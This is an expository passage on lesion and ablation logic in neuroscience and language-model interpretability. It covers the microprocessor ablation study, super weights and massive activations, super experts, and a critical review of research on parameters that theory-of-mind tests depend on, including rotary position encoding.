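Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, found the same mismatch on a much larger scale. They simulated all 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, in the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. The simulated chip could start up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. They forced the transistor to stay on rather than removing it, so the rest of the chip may have received a false signal, as can happen in a badly chosen ablation.

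| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) About 5% of the transistors were therefore necessary for only one game. A transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong and another necessary only for Space Invaders would make a perfect double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that these are a Donkey Kong transistor and a Space Invaders transistor, because transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, which any program can use. A transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong probably takes part in an operation that the other two games don't happen to rely on before their first frame, and a fourth game might well rely on it too.

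Recording the transistors' activity was no more reliable a guide to their function. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. Researchers who found cells like this in a brain might take them for brightness detectors. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, and they know from the chip's design that none is directly related to the pixel's brightness.

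The chip does have modules that engineers can locate on the silicon. One does arithmetic, others store numbers, and another decodes instructions. The experiment did not reveal them because starting a game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording think they could have learned more from the lesions if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They also warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains, which differ in many ways, including redundancy. But they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

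### What defenders of the method claim

Davies argues that these counterexamples refute the claim that a double dissociation logically entails separate modules, which few neuropsychologists make. Teuber did write of "conclusive proof", but by 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz had pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow with certainty. On Davies's account, which owes much to the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart, researchers infer the best available explanation. They compare particular theories and ask which best accounts for the patients' performance together with all the other evidence.

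KF's case supports this account. It mattered because it contradicted a specific prediction of the leading theory, and it would have done so even if nobody had studied HM. Another patient, GR, similarly contradicted psychologists' belief that readers had to convert print into sound before they could reach a word's meaning. GR read "guilty" as "hangman", which is close in meaning but shares no sounds with it, so he must have reached the meaning by some other route.

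The critics' position is fairly close to this. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), rejects double dissociation as a general method for finding modules, partly because two tasks may differ only in their back-up strategies. A healthy person uses the legs and the right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. Someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write on the board, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. However, Chater accepts that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it.

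Davies's defence is right about the logic, but the best available explanation may still be false. Chater and Ganis point out that a simple diagram of how their memory circuit works would seem incompatible with the lesion results. A researcher who had only those results and chose the theory that best explained them would probably have rejected the correct theory.

Coltheart's method also relies on three assumptions: that the mind consists of partly independent components, that all healthy people have the same ones, and that brain damage can remove components but not add new ones. The last two are easier to satisfy in an artificial network. A researcher can make both lesions in copies of the same network, so differences between individuals do not matter. The researcher can also keep the remaining weights fixed so that the network cannot learn a new method, although other components may still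 compensate within a run. The question under investigation is whether the network has partly independent components.

### When the inference is strong

The inference is strongest when the result contradicts a rival theory stated in advance. To contradict a theory that both tasks draw on one shared capacity, the scores must cross over between the two lesions by more than chance would produce. For patients, *Wanted* (Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, 2003) proposes statistical tests that account for the small number of healthy people with whom researchers usually compare a patient. In artificial networks, including the large language models in which double dissociations have since been reported, researchers can damage many random sets of components of the same size as the original lesions and count how often an equally large crossover appears.

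Complete removal is better evidence than partial damage that two tasks depend on different parts of a system. Davies describes a system of two modules that both tasks need, in which task 1 depends more on the first module and task 2 on the second. Partial damage to each module can produce a double dissociation, because the task that depends less on the damaged module can still be done with what is left. Removing either module completely should impair both tasks, unless something else can take over. If each complete removal still impairs only one task, the tasks depend on different parts, though Chater notes that these parts may be tiny compared with the machinery the tasks share.

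The tasks also need to match the operation the component supposedly performs. If a set of neurons does addition, removing it should impair addition whether the sum is written in numerals, written in words or part of a longer problem, but should not impair other tasks that are just as hard and use the same numbers. Jonas and Kording's three games could not provide this test, because each game combined many operations.

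Even a result that passes all these tests may come from two regulatory points rather than two modules. If the oven and the lights in a house have separate fuses, blowing one fuse at a time produces a perfect double dissociation.

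## Single weights whose removal stops a language model from writing

Some language models have a single weight without which they cannot write coherent text. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly seven billion weights in Meta's Llama-7B to zero, and the model produced gibberish. They call such a weight a super weight.

### Finding the weight

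Super weights lie in the feed-forward layers, usually near the start of the network. In Llama models, a feed-forward layer computes two long lists of numbers instead of one, passes only one of them through the non-linear function, and multiplies the two entry by entry. The matrix that then returns the result to the size of the residual stream is called the down-projection. If $X_{ik}$ is entry $k$ of the multiplied list for token $i$, and $W_{jk}$ is the weight that carries it to entry $j$ of the stream, the output is

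$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

Normally thousands of terms contribute to this sum. But if one $X_{ik}$ and the weight that multiplies it are both far larger than the rest, their product makes up nearly all of it. Yu and colleagues use this to find super weights by running the model once, on a single prompt, and recording the largest input and output of the down-projection in each layer. In Llama-7B both spike in layer 2 (counting from zero), the input at entry 7003 and the output at entry 3968. The super weight is the one that connects these two entries.

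They then set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the extreme values have mostly gone. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and the most found in any model was six. The search doesn't test any capacity, so it can't be biased towards weights that matter for a particular one.

### What removing it does

The super weight is not the largest weight in the model. For comparison, Yu and colleagues kept it and removed the 7,000 largest other weights. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests, accuracy on one of them (LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage), and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

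| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | LAMBADA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.67 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |

Most of the damaged model's scores were close to what guessing would give. It did somewhat better on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, where it got 39.6% right, compared with about 25% for guessing.

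The damaged model also gave more probability to very common words and punctuation marks. The probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that has lost most of the information about the sentence and can rely only on general word frequencies.

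### One enormous activation

Once layer 2 has added the spike to the residual stream, it stays there until a later layer cancels it. Yu and colleagues found that the spike kept the same size and position through the network, whatever the prompt, and that removing the super weight reduced the spike by 75%.

To see how much of the damage comes from losing this activation, they removed the weight and restored the activation at the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, which they estimate recovers about 42% of the loss. The true figure may be lower, because their table seems to contain a copying error. On two of the seven tests, it gives the restored model exactly the same score as the intact one, to two decimal places, although the restored model is far from recovered on the other five. Using only those five, the recovery is about 31%. The restored model's perplexity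 also remained above 700.

The activation therefore explains only part of the damage. A super weight affects the same entry of the stream at every token, so some of the rest probably comes from tokens whose activations Yu and colleagues did not restore.

### A value that hardly depends on the text

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already described these extreme values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is about 1,000 times larger than the median activation around it. In Llama-2-7B they found at most four among about 40,000 activations in a short text. These occurred in entries 1415 and 2533 of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The super weight that Yu and colleagues later identified in the same model writes to entry 2533.

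Massive activations vary very little between texts for their size. Over 100 texts, the largest one in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the largest in Llama-2-13B averaged −1,278 with a standard deviation under 15. By comparison, an ordinary activation in Llama-2-13B averaged −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6.

Sun and colleagues then tried the two kinds of ablation used on component 1 in the invented example. When they set the massive activations of Llama-2-13B to zero, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 71.9% to 37.5%. When they instead set these activations to their average over other texts, perplexity stayed at 4.88 and accuracy at 71.9%. The smaller model gave the same result. Setting an equal number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm.

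The model therefore needs these values to be present, but they don't need to carry information about the text. The average is unlikely to fall midway between an "on" value and an "off" value, since the value barely changes between texts. However, Sun and colleagues fixed only the size of the activations and still let the model determine which tokens would have them.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both interventions on a wider range of models. Replacing the massive activations with their average preserved performance in almost all cases, but the effect of setting them to zero varied enormously. Zeroing raised Mistral-7B's perplexity from 4.99 to about 26 million, and Gemma-2-9B's only from 6.38 to 7.09. A model can therefore have massive activations without depending on them, and Owen and colleagues found no clear sign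 of which models do depend on them.

### How a constant shapes attention

Before an attention head receives a token's vector, the layer rescales the vector to a standard size. If two entries are enormous, rescaling shrinks the others to nearly zero. The heads then receive nearly the same vector for that token, regardless of which word the token stands for.

In the layers after the massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that carry them, which are called attention sinks. Sun and colleagues found that these tokens contribute almost the same values at every position in the text, so the attention heads in effect add a constant to the residual stream. Engineers often build such constants, called bias terms, into a network deliberately. Here the network seems to have learned its own, using a token that carries little meaning.

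To test this, they trained three small GPT-2 models, one with extra trainable numbers that could serve as a bias in each attention head. All three performed equally well, but the one with the built-in bias developed no massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that changes to a model's design can suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. A trained model may collapse without its massive activations because the rest of it came to depend on them during training, even though a model with a different design could have learned to write without any.

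### Further back along the chain

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that one or two early layers create the massive activations, and that layers near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, an early feed-forward layer strongly amplifies one particular direction in its input.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this explanation, which assumes that the layer's non-linear function leaves its input almost unchanged. That was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. They argue that a single entry of the layer's input controls the spike. In Llama-3.2-1B this is entry 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one random sequence, while every other entry for that token was below 2 in magnitude.

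If this entry has a large value $x$, the layer's output is approximately

$$y \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\, \omega_j$$

Here $\omega_j$ is the direction in which neuron $j$ changes the stream, and $\alpha_j$ combines how strongly the entry drives that neuron with how large the neuron's effect is. The value $x$ is squared because it enlarges both of the lists that the layer multiplies together. In Llama-3.2-1B, neuron 1417 accounts for almost the whole sum, and its direction closely matches the massive activations. When Mao and colleagues gave the layer random inputs, it produced massive activations if they moved the largest value to entry 894, but not if they moved it to either of two other entries.

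A super weight is one link in a chain that runs from an input entry, through a neuron and a few weights, to a massive activation and then to attention. Damaging the chain at any of several points could cause much the same collapse.

### How many models have super weights

A search with one prompt might pick out weights that matter only for that prompt. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) checked this by running 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text through the small open model OLMo-1B in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 samples, while the next most frequent position did so in 63%.

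Removing two super weights from the larger OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but lowered its accuracy on ARC-Easy only from 73.3% to 60.5%. To write, a model has to pick a sensible token from its whole vocabulary again and again, whereas on ARC-Easy it only has to give the right answer a higher probability than three wrong ones. OLMo-7B could evidently still use much of what it had learned about science. OLMo-1B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B lost more, all falling to between 25% and 27% on the same test.

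Subramanian and colleagues removed two weights from each of five further models and found no measurable effect. They conclude that not all language models depend on super weights, but they chose the weights by size, not by looking for activation spikes. Yu and colleagues had already shown that thousands of very large weights can be removed without much harm, so these results don't show that the five models lack super weights.

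At least two of the five models probably have something similar. Owen and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B collapse when their massive activations are set to zero, and Mao and colleagues traced those of Llama-3.2-1B to a single neuron. Gemma-2-9B is more likely to be a real exception, since its standard version performed almost as well after Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations.

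### Important weights are poor places to train

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether training only these few important weights is an efficient way to teach a model a new task. They used ARC-Easy, on which OLMo-1B scores 60.65% before any extra training.

| What they trained in OLMo-1B | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|
| 100 super weights | 25.30% |
| 4,096 super weights | 26.30% |
| 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix | 64.18% |
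| A coordinated change to the whole of those matrices | 68.77% |

Training the supposedly important weights reduced the model's performance to chance, while training randomly chosen weights improved it slightly. The result for random weights comes from a single run, but the gap is very large.

The consistency check found only 58 positions that ever produced the largest spikes, so most of the 4,096 positions labelled "super weights" must be something else. The positions came from a ranking by size according to the paper's methods section, but from activation spikes according to its limitations section.

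The cause of the failure is also unclear. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that large weights produce large activations, which lead to large, destabilising updates, but they also argue that the training procedure suppresses updates to super weights. The trained weights changed by about 8% on average. Yu and colleagues found in other models that moderately increasing the super weight alone did no harm and sometimes helped a little, so the damage may come from changing many large weights at once.

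The result still shows that a model's sensitivity to a weight is a poor guide to where the model can learn. Changing a weight that affects every text will disturb much more than the answers to science questions.

### Super experts

Some large models replace each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that Qwen3-30B-A3B depends heavily on three of its 6,144 experts. These three are in consecutive early layers and build up the massive activations step by step. Without them the massive activations disappear, and Su and colleagues report that the attention sinks collapse too.

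Removing the three experts raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing random experts left it at 8.71. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 89.6% to 42.4%, but on ARC-Easy it fell only from 79.5% to 76.1%. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten of the 15,677 experts cut the score on a harder mathematics test from 97.6% to 4.0%, although perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18.

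Removing these experts from DeepSeek-R1 also made it fail programming and advanced science questions, so these scores alone do not establish that the experts specialise in mathematics. Mathematics may be more fragile than other tasks, because one early mistake in a long solution can spoil everything after it. Since these experts produce the same kind of near-constant values as super weights, their apparent specialisation reflects the tests more than what the experts compute.

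### Repairing the damage with other weights

In a forum post, an independent researcher described removing one super weight from OLMo-1B and then repairing the model through training. The removal raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher froze the damaged model and trained only a correction to one row of the down-projection matrix, with the goal of matching the intact model's predictions. That row contains all the weights that write to the same entry of the stream as the removed one.

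After 400 training steps on a laptop, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, undoing about 93% of the damage as measured by the logarithm of perplexity. The correction was distributed over many weights in the row rather than simply recreating the missing one, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the model much worse again. Words about sea creatures were among the most disturbed, and the author tentatively suggested that the weight serves a marine feature. A few affected words are weak evidence for that, because the damage reaches nearly all text. This was one run on one small model, without peer review, but it suggests that other weights can do most of what the super weight did.

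The evidence favours treating a super weight as a regulatory point. The main activation it produces is almost the same for every text, so that activation cannot contain the information needed to choose the next word in a particular text. The evidence is weaker for the weight itself, because restoring the activation brought back less than half of the lost accuracy. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the weight's effects on other tokens are also constant, which could be done by holding its contribution at a fixed average for every token.

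## A few parameters that theory-of-mind tests depend on

Super weights are found by searching for extreme values. Researchers can also start from a capacity and search for the parameters that affect it most. Wu, Guo and colleagues did this for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, a preprint whose journal version appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025. They tested 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and one of a different design called Jamba. In 13 of the 14, changing at most five parameters in every 100,000 lowered the average score on theory-of-mind tests by between 6 and 24 points.

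### Stories about mistaken beliefs

The tests come from a study by Michal Kosinski. In one kind of story, James puts his car keys in a drawer and goes out, and his wife Linda moves them to a key cabinet while he is away. The model has to complete one sentence about where the keys are (the cabinet) and another about where James will look for them (the drawer). In the other kind, a bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn, and Sam reads the label without looking inside.

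Each false-belief story has three control versions in which the character's belief is true. James watches Linda move the keys, or she phones to tell him she moved them, or she leaves them where they are. The controls help detect models that answer by a simple rule. For example, a model that always named the drawer would pass the false-belief story but fail the one in which James watches the move.

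Wu and colleagues report a theory-of-mind score averaged over all eight versions. Two involve a false belief and six a true one, so three-quarters of the score comes from stories in which nobody is mistaken.

Researchers dispute whether the tests measure theory of mind at all. Tomer Ullman argued in 2023 that models often fail when small details of the test stories change. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a 2025 letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues recommend ruling out further explanations, such as associative learning. A model may complete the stories correctly, and so score highly, without representing anybody's beliefs.

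### Scoring every parameter

To find the parameters that matter, Wu and colleagues wrote their own stories of the same kind and measured the model's loss on each, meaning how little probability it gave to the right final word. As in attribution patching, they used a backward pass, here to find the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, called its gradient. If $g_{ij}$ is the gradient for parameter $j$ on story $i$, the parameter's score over $n$ stories is

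$$s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{ij}^2$$

Squaring prevents gradients of opposite sign from cancelling. A parameter with gradients of +3 and −3 on two stories has an average gradient of zero, but its score is 9.

These scores form the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix, which engineers use as an easily computed estimate of how sharply the loss curves. On the training data, the loss is nearly flat in every direction by the end of training, so the harm from changing a parameter depends mainly on the curvature. But the loss may not be flat on stories that the model often gets wrong. The score also leaves out how far the parameter will move, which attribution patching includes.

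In each weight matrix, Wu and colleagues marked the small fraction of parameters with the highest scores. Changing all of these lowered the model's performance on theory-of-mind tests but also made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. They therefore calculated the same scores on C4, a large collection of web pages, marked the highest-scoring fraction again, and dropped from the first list any parameter that was also on the second. They set each parameter still on the first list to the average of the unmarked ones in its matrix. These averages are usually close to zero, so this is nearly the same as deleting the parameter.

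The subtraction can leave parameters that matter for general abilities in the theory-of-mind set. If both lists contain the top 3 parameters in every 100,000, a parameter that just misses the cutoff for web text can stay in the set, although it matters a great deal for web text. Wu and colleagues also measured the loss on the stories only at the final word, which depends on details from several sentences earlier, but measured the loss on web text at every word, and a model can predict many of those from the few words before. A parameter that helps the model look up earlier details could therefore score high on the stories and low on web text even if it has nothing to do with beliefs.

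### What the change did to the scores

The table shows six of the 15 models before and after the change. "Instruct" marks versions that developers trained further to follow instructions. The two middle columns are averages calculated from the published scores.

| Model | All stories | False-belief stories | True-belief controls | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.69 → 49.00 | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
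| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.81 → 51.69 | 77.8 → 80.0 | 55.2 → 42.3 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.69 → 47.81 | 38.8 → 38.8 | 73.3 → 50.8 | 7.14 → 7.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.88 → 43.44 | 48.8 → 18.8 | 72.9 → 51.7 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.25 → 38.13 | 14.5 → 33.8 | 46.2 → 39.6 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.81 → 63.44 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

The best evidence for a specific effect on theory of mind comes from Llama-3-8B. Its score on false-belief stories fell by more than half, while its score on the controls fell by about a tenth. Qwen2.5-7B shows a similar but weaker contrast. Qwen2-7B's score fell sharply on the controls but did not fall on the false-belief stories.

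Across the 14 models other than Jamba, the change did not consistently do more harm on false-belief stories than on the controls. Scores fell by an average of 8.7 points on the false-belief stories and 12.7 on the controls, and nine of the 14 models lost more points on the controls. Some of these models had few points to lose on the false-belief stories because their starting scores were so low. As a proportion of the starting score, about half the models lost more on the false-belief stories and about half lost more on the controls.

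Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score stayed nearly constant because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. Its score rose from 18.5% to 54.5% on the story in which Sam has read only the misleading label, and fell from 77% to 40% on the one in which someone has told her what is in the bag. The damaged model may simply have become more likely to answer with the word on the label, which is right in the first story and wrong in the second. Similarly, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 87.5% to 96% on the misleading-label story and fell from 41% to 17% on the version in which the character looks inside.

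Wu and colleagues describe the increases in perplexity as marginal. That is fair for Llama-3.2-3B, whose perplexity rose only from 7.82 to 7.86 while its theory-of-mind score fell from 50.63 to 42.94, but less so for Llama-3-8B, whose perplexity rose by 21%. By comparison, removing 7,000 large weights from the older Llama-7B raised its perplexity by about 7%. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lost the most on false-belief stories relative to the controls, also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

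### How rotary position encoding works

Wu and colleagues trace the damage to how most current models represent word order. For each token, an attention head computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The head multiplies the query of token $i$ by the key of an earlier token $j$, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A higher sum gives $j$ a larger share of $i$'s attention.

This sum doesn't depend on where the two tokens stand in the text. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, adds that information by rotation. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. Before the head compares a query with a key, it turns every arrow by an angle proportional to its token's position. Pair $m$ then contributes

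$$|q_m|\,|k_m|\cos\bigl(\varphi_m + (i-j)\,g_m\bigr)$$

where $|q_m|$ and $|k_m|$ are the lengths of the two arrows, $\varphi_m$ is the angle between them before rotation, and $g_m$ is the pair's speed of rotation. Only the distance between the tokens, $i-j$, affects the result, because turning both arrows by the same amount leaves the angle between them unchanged.

The pairs rotate at very different speeds, or frequencies. In the original version, the fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. Inserting an extra token between two others therefore moves the fastest pair's arrows about 57 degrees further apart and the slowest pair's arrows less than a hundredth of a degree.

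The formula multiplies the cosine by the lengths of the arrows, so pairs with long arrows have the most influence over where a head attends. In trained models, a few slow pairs usually have much longer arrows than the rest. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) found such a band of frequencies consistently across several models. Wu and colleagues call these the dominant frequencies.

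### From the changed weights to the attention sinks

The parameters that Wu and colleagues changed in the query and key matrices lie close to the dominant frequencies. In layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, for example, the longest arrows are around pairs 39 and 40, and the sensitive parameters cluster there too. The parameters are clearly not scattered at random, but the comparison across layers makes agreement easier to find. Wu and colleagues match the dominant frequency with the closest of the three frequencies they changed most often, instead of using only the top one.

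The first token usually carries massive activations and acts as an attention sink. Wu and colleagues measured the average angle between the queries and the first token's key at positions where attention to that token had changed. The angle was 66.35 degrees before rotary encoding, 66.46 after it, and 69.22 after they changed the sensitive parameters. The query and key match less well at a larger angle, so the first token receives less attention.

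Some of that attention then moves to other tokens. Over 30% of the attention sinks in layer 10 shifted, which Wu and colleagues define as a change in attention of more than 0.01. On the opening of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, the attention of one head in the first layer moved from words such as "the" and "of" to commas. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model picks up irrelevant information and understands the text less well.

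The first token may account for less of this than they suggest. Multiplying the average lengths and angles they report gives an estimate of the match between queries and keys. It falls from about 22 to 18 for the first token and rises from about −35 to −26 for the other tokens, so roughly two-thirds of the narrowing of the gap comes from the other tokens. This estimate is rough because the product of averages can differ from the average of the products. The threshold of 0.01 is also low. A head whose attention to the first token fell from 90% to 88.5% would count as shifted.

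The evidence also does not show that shifted attention sinks cause the wrong answers. Both follow the same parameter change, but either could happen without the other. To test this, a researcher could keep the changed parameters and restore attention to the first token to its original level. If the theory-of-mind score recovered, that would indicate that the shift in the sinks had caused the loss.

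### Copying text and answering exam questions

Most of the damaged models also became much worse at repeating passages of 2 to 100 tokens, especially long ones. Wu and colleagues take this as a loss of "contextual localization", the ability to find where something is in a text. But their score is the proportion of the passage's tokens that appear anywhere in the output. A model that repeated every word in reverse order would score 100%, so the test cannot detect a loss of word order.

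Most models also did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Scores fell sharply in subjects including business ethics and moral scenarios, but fell little or even rose in high school mathematics and global facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the affected subjects are closer to theory of mind. But scores also fell sharply in logical fallacies, which has no obvious connection with other people's beliefs. Questions in the affected subjects may instead require more careful reading. Comparing questions of similar length and difficulty would help separate the two explanations.

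Jamba, which combines attention layers with layers of another type, called Mamba, and has no rotary encoding, also complicates the account. Wu and colleagues changed various fractions of its parameters, and none of these changes lowered its theory-of-mind score. They take this as evidence that rotary encoding makes the other models vulnerable, but Jamba differs from those models in much more than its position encoding. Even when intact, Jamba copies long passages badly, yet it does about as well on the stories as the intact Llama-3-8B. Good copying is evidently not necessary for a good theory-of-mind score, at least in a model of this design.

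### Tracking position or matching content

Other findings about the slow pairs conflict with the claim that the damage concerns position. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 7B. They found that heads that attend by position alone, for example always to the previous token, rely on the fastest pairs. These work well because their arrows align at one distance and quickly move apart at others. The slow pairs change little with distance, so they are better at finding a particular kind of content wherever it occurs. In one head that detects apostrophes, a slow pair also seems to direct attention to the first token when the previous token isn't an apostrophe.

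Barbero and colleagues then trained models with two billion parameters from scratch and switched off the rotation in the slowest quarter of the pairs, so those pairs could no longer carry information about distance. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441. It was 4.859 without any rotation, so the model needs rotation, but apparently not in its slowest pairs.

At the speeds in Wu and colleagues' formula, the dominant pairs in layer 2 of Llama-3-8B turn by less than 10 degrees over 100 tokens, about the length of a story, even though they aren't the very slowest pairs. They therefore carry very little information about whether Linda moved the keys before or after James left. Wu and colleagues also found that rotary encoding changed the angle between the queries and the first token's key by only 0.11 degrees, so this angle contained hardly any positional information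 for the new parameters to destroy. Changing the parameters more likely disturbed how heads match content and how strongly they attend to the first token by default.

In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) show how such damage can affect tasks without social content. They found that the largest entries in queries and keys cluster at low frequencies in models with rotary encoding. They found no such clusters in Jamba and several other models without rotary encoding. While the model read the prompt, they replaced the largest entry in each query and key with an average value. They changed activations, whereas Wu and colleagues changed weights, but both interventions affect the same part of the attention calculation.

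| Llama-3-8B | Intact | Largest entries replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a 6-digit key in meaningless text | 100% | 9% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 76.9% | 4.0% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 95.4% | 11.0% |
| Facts about cities | 99.4% | 88.2% |
| Facts about sport | 95.0% | 74.5% |

Replacing the smallest entries instead made almost no difference. Jin and colleagues conclude that the large entries matter mainly for using information in the prompt and much less for recalling facts learned in training. In another test consistent with this, they told the model that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. On questions like this, the intact model performed at chance and the damaged one did better, apparently because it made less use of the false statement.

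Their intervention was much more drastic than Wu and colleagues' change. A score of 11% on classifying reviews as positive or negative is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The factual questions are also short, which may partly explain why performance on them survived. Still, if finding a key in meaningless text depends so heavily on a mechanism, that mechanism is unlikely to be specific to beliefs. Damaging it would also reduce performance on false-belief stories, because the model has to combine details from several sentences.

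### The most damaging fraction

For each model, Wu and colleagues tried 25 fractions of the parameters, from 0.2 to 5 in every 100,000, and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most. They chose it using the same stories they reported scores on, which exaggerates the effect. If all 25 fractions had the same true effect and chance moved each score by a typical 2.5 points, the lowest score would on average be about 5 points too low. The 23-point fall in Qwen2.5-7B is too large to explain this way, but selection might account for much of the 6-point fall in one of the DeepSeek models. Choosing the fraction on half of the stories and reporting the result on the other half would remove the problem.

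As a control, Wu and colleagues changed the same fractions of randomly chosen parameters and found virtually no effect. Scores stayed almost level across these fractions, so selecting the worst one would not have produced a large fall. But the paper shows this result in a single panel, apparently for one model, whereas it gives each of the 14 models its own panel for the sensitive parameters.

The random control is also too weak. Most parameters are small, so setting a random one to its matrix's average barely changes it. The sensitive parameters are concentrated in a limited number of rows and columns, where many changes can affect the same query or key entry, while the random ones are scattered over the whole matrix. A stricter control would choose random parameters of similar size from the same rows and columns. If changing these did as much damage, selection by squared gradients would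 have located a vulnerable region of the network rather than a special set of parameters within it.

Even the stricter control could not show that the parameters are specific to theory of mind, because removing a super weight also does far more damage than removing other large weights, and nearly everything the model writes depends on that super weight.

### Masks from other tasks

To test for specificity, researchers would need to apply the same method to tasks that require close reading but no reasoning about minds. The preprint reports no such comparison. One possible task is finding a key in a long text. A closer match would be a story in which someone photographs the keys in the drawer, Linda moves them, and the model has to say where they are in the photograph. The correct answer again differs from the keys' real location, but nobody holds a false belief.

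The researchers would calculate the scores at the final word of each story, exclude the parameters that matter for web text, and use separate stories to choose the fraction of parameters to select. They could then alter each task's set of parameters and test the model on both tasks. If altering each set mainly harmed its own task, this would be a double dissociation between reasoning about beliefs and reasoning about photographs. If the two sets overlapped heavily, or altering either one harmed both tasks equally, the parameters would be ones the model uses to read passages in general.

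Other tasks could show which part of that mechanism is involved. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, 2025) introduces some tasks that depend only on the tokens' positions and others that depend only on their identities. Performance on both kinds depended on whether the attention heads could use the appropriate frequencies. If changing the theory-of-mind parameters mainly affected performance on the positional tasks, that would support Wu and colleagues' explanation. The findings about slow pairs suggest that performance would fall more on the tasks that depend on token identity.

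### Sensitive parameters and specialised ones

The existing evidence best supports calling the parameters sensitive, the word Wu and colleagues mostly use. In their abstract, they also acknowledge the losses in copying and language understanding. They make a stronger claim when they write that the parameters are specifically sensitive to theory-of-mind tasks. In the seminar slides *Sparsity and Scaling*, Wu goes further still, describing the goal as isolating parameters "exclusive to ToM reasoning" and warning that compressing a model could destroy its "social circuits".

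The warning about compression is reasonable, but the risk isn't particularly to social reasoning. Jin and colleagues tested three methods that save memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. The two that protect unusually large values preserved performance on all tasks. The third, which doesn't protect them, reduced accuracy on mathematics problems to about 75% of its original level, but the model still answered factual questions well.

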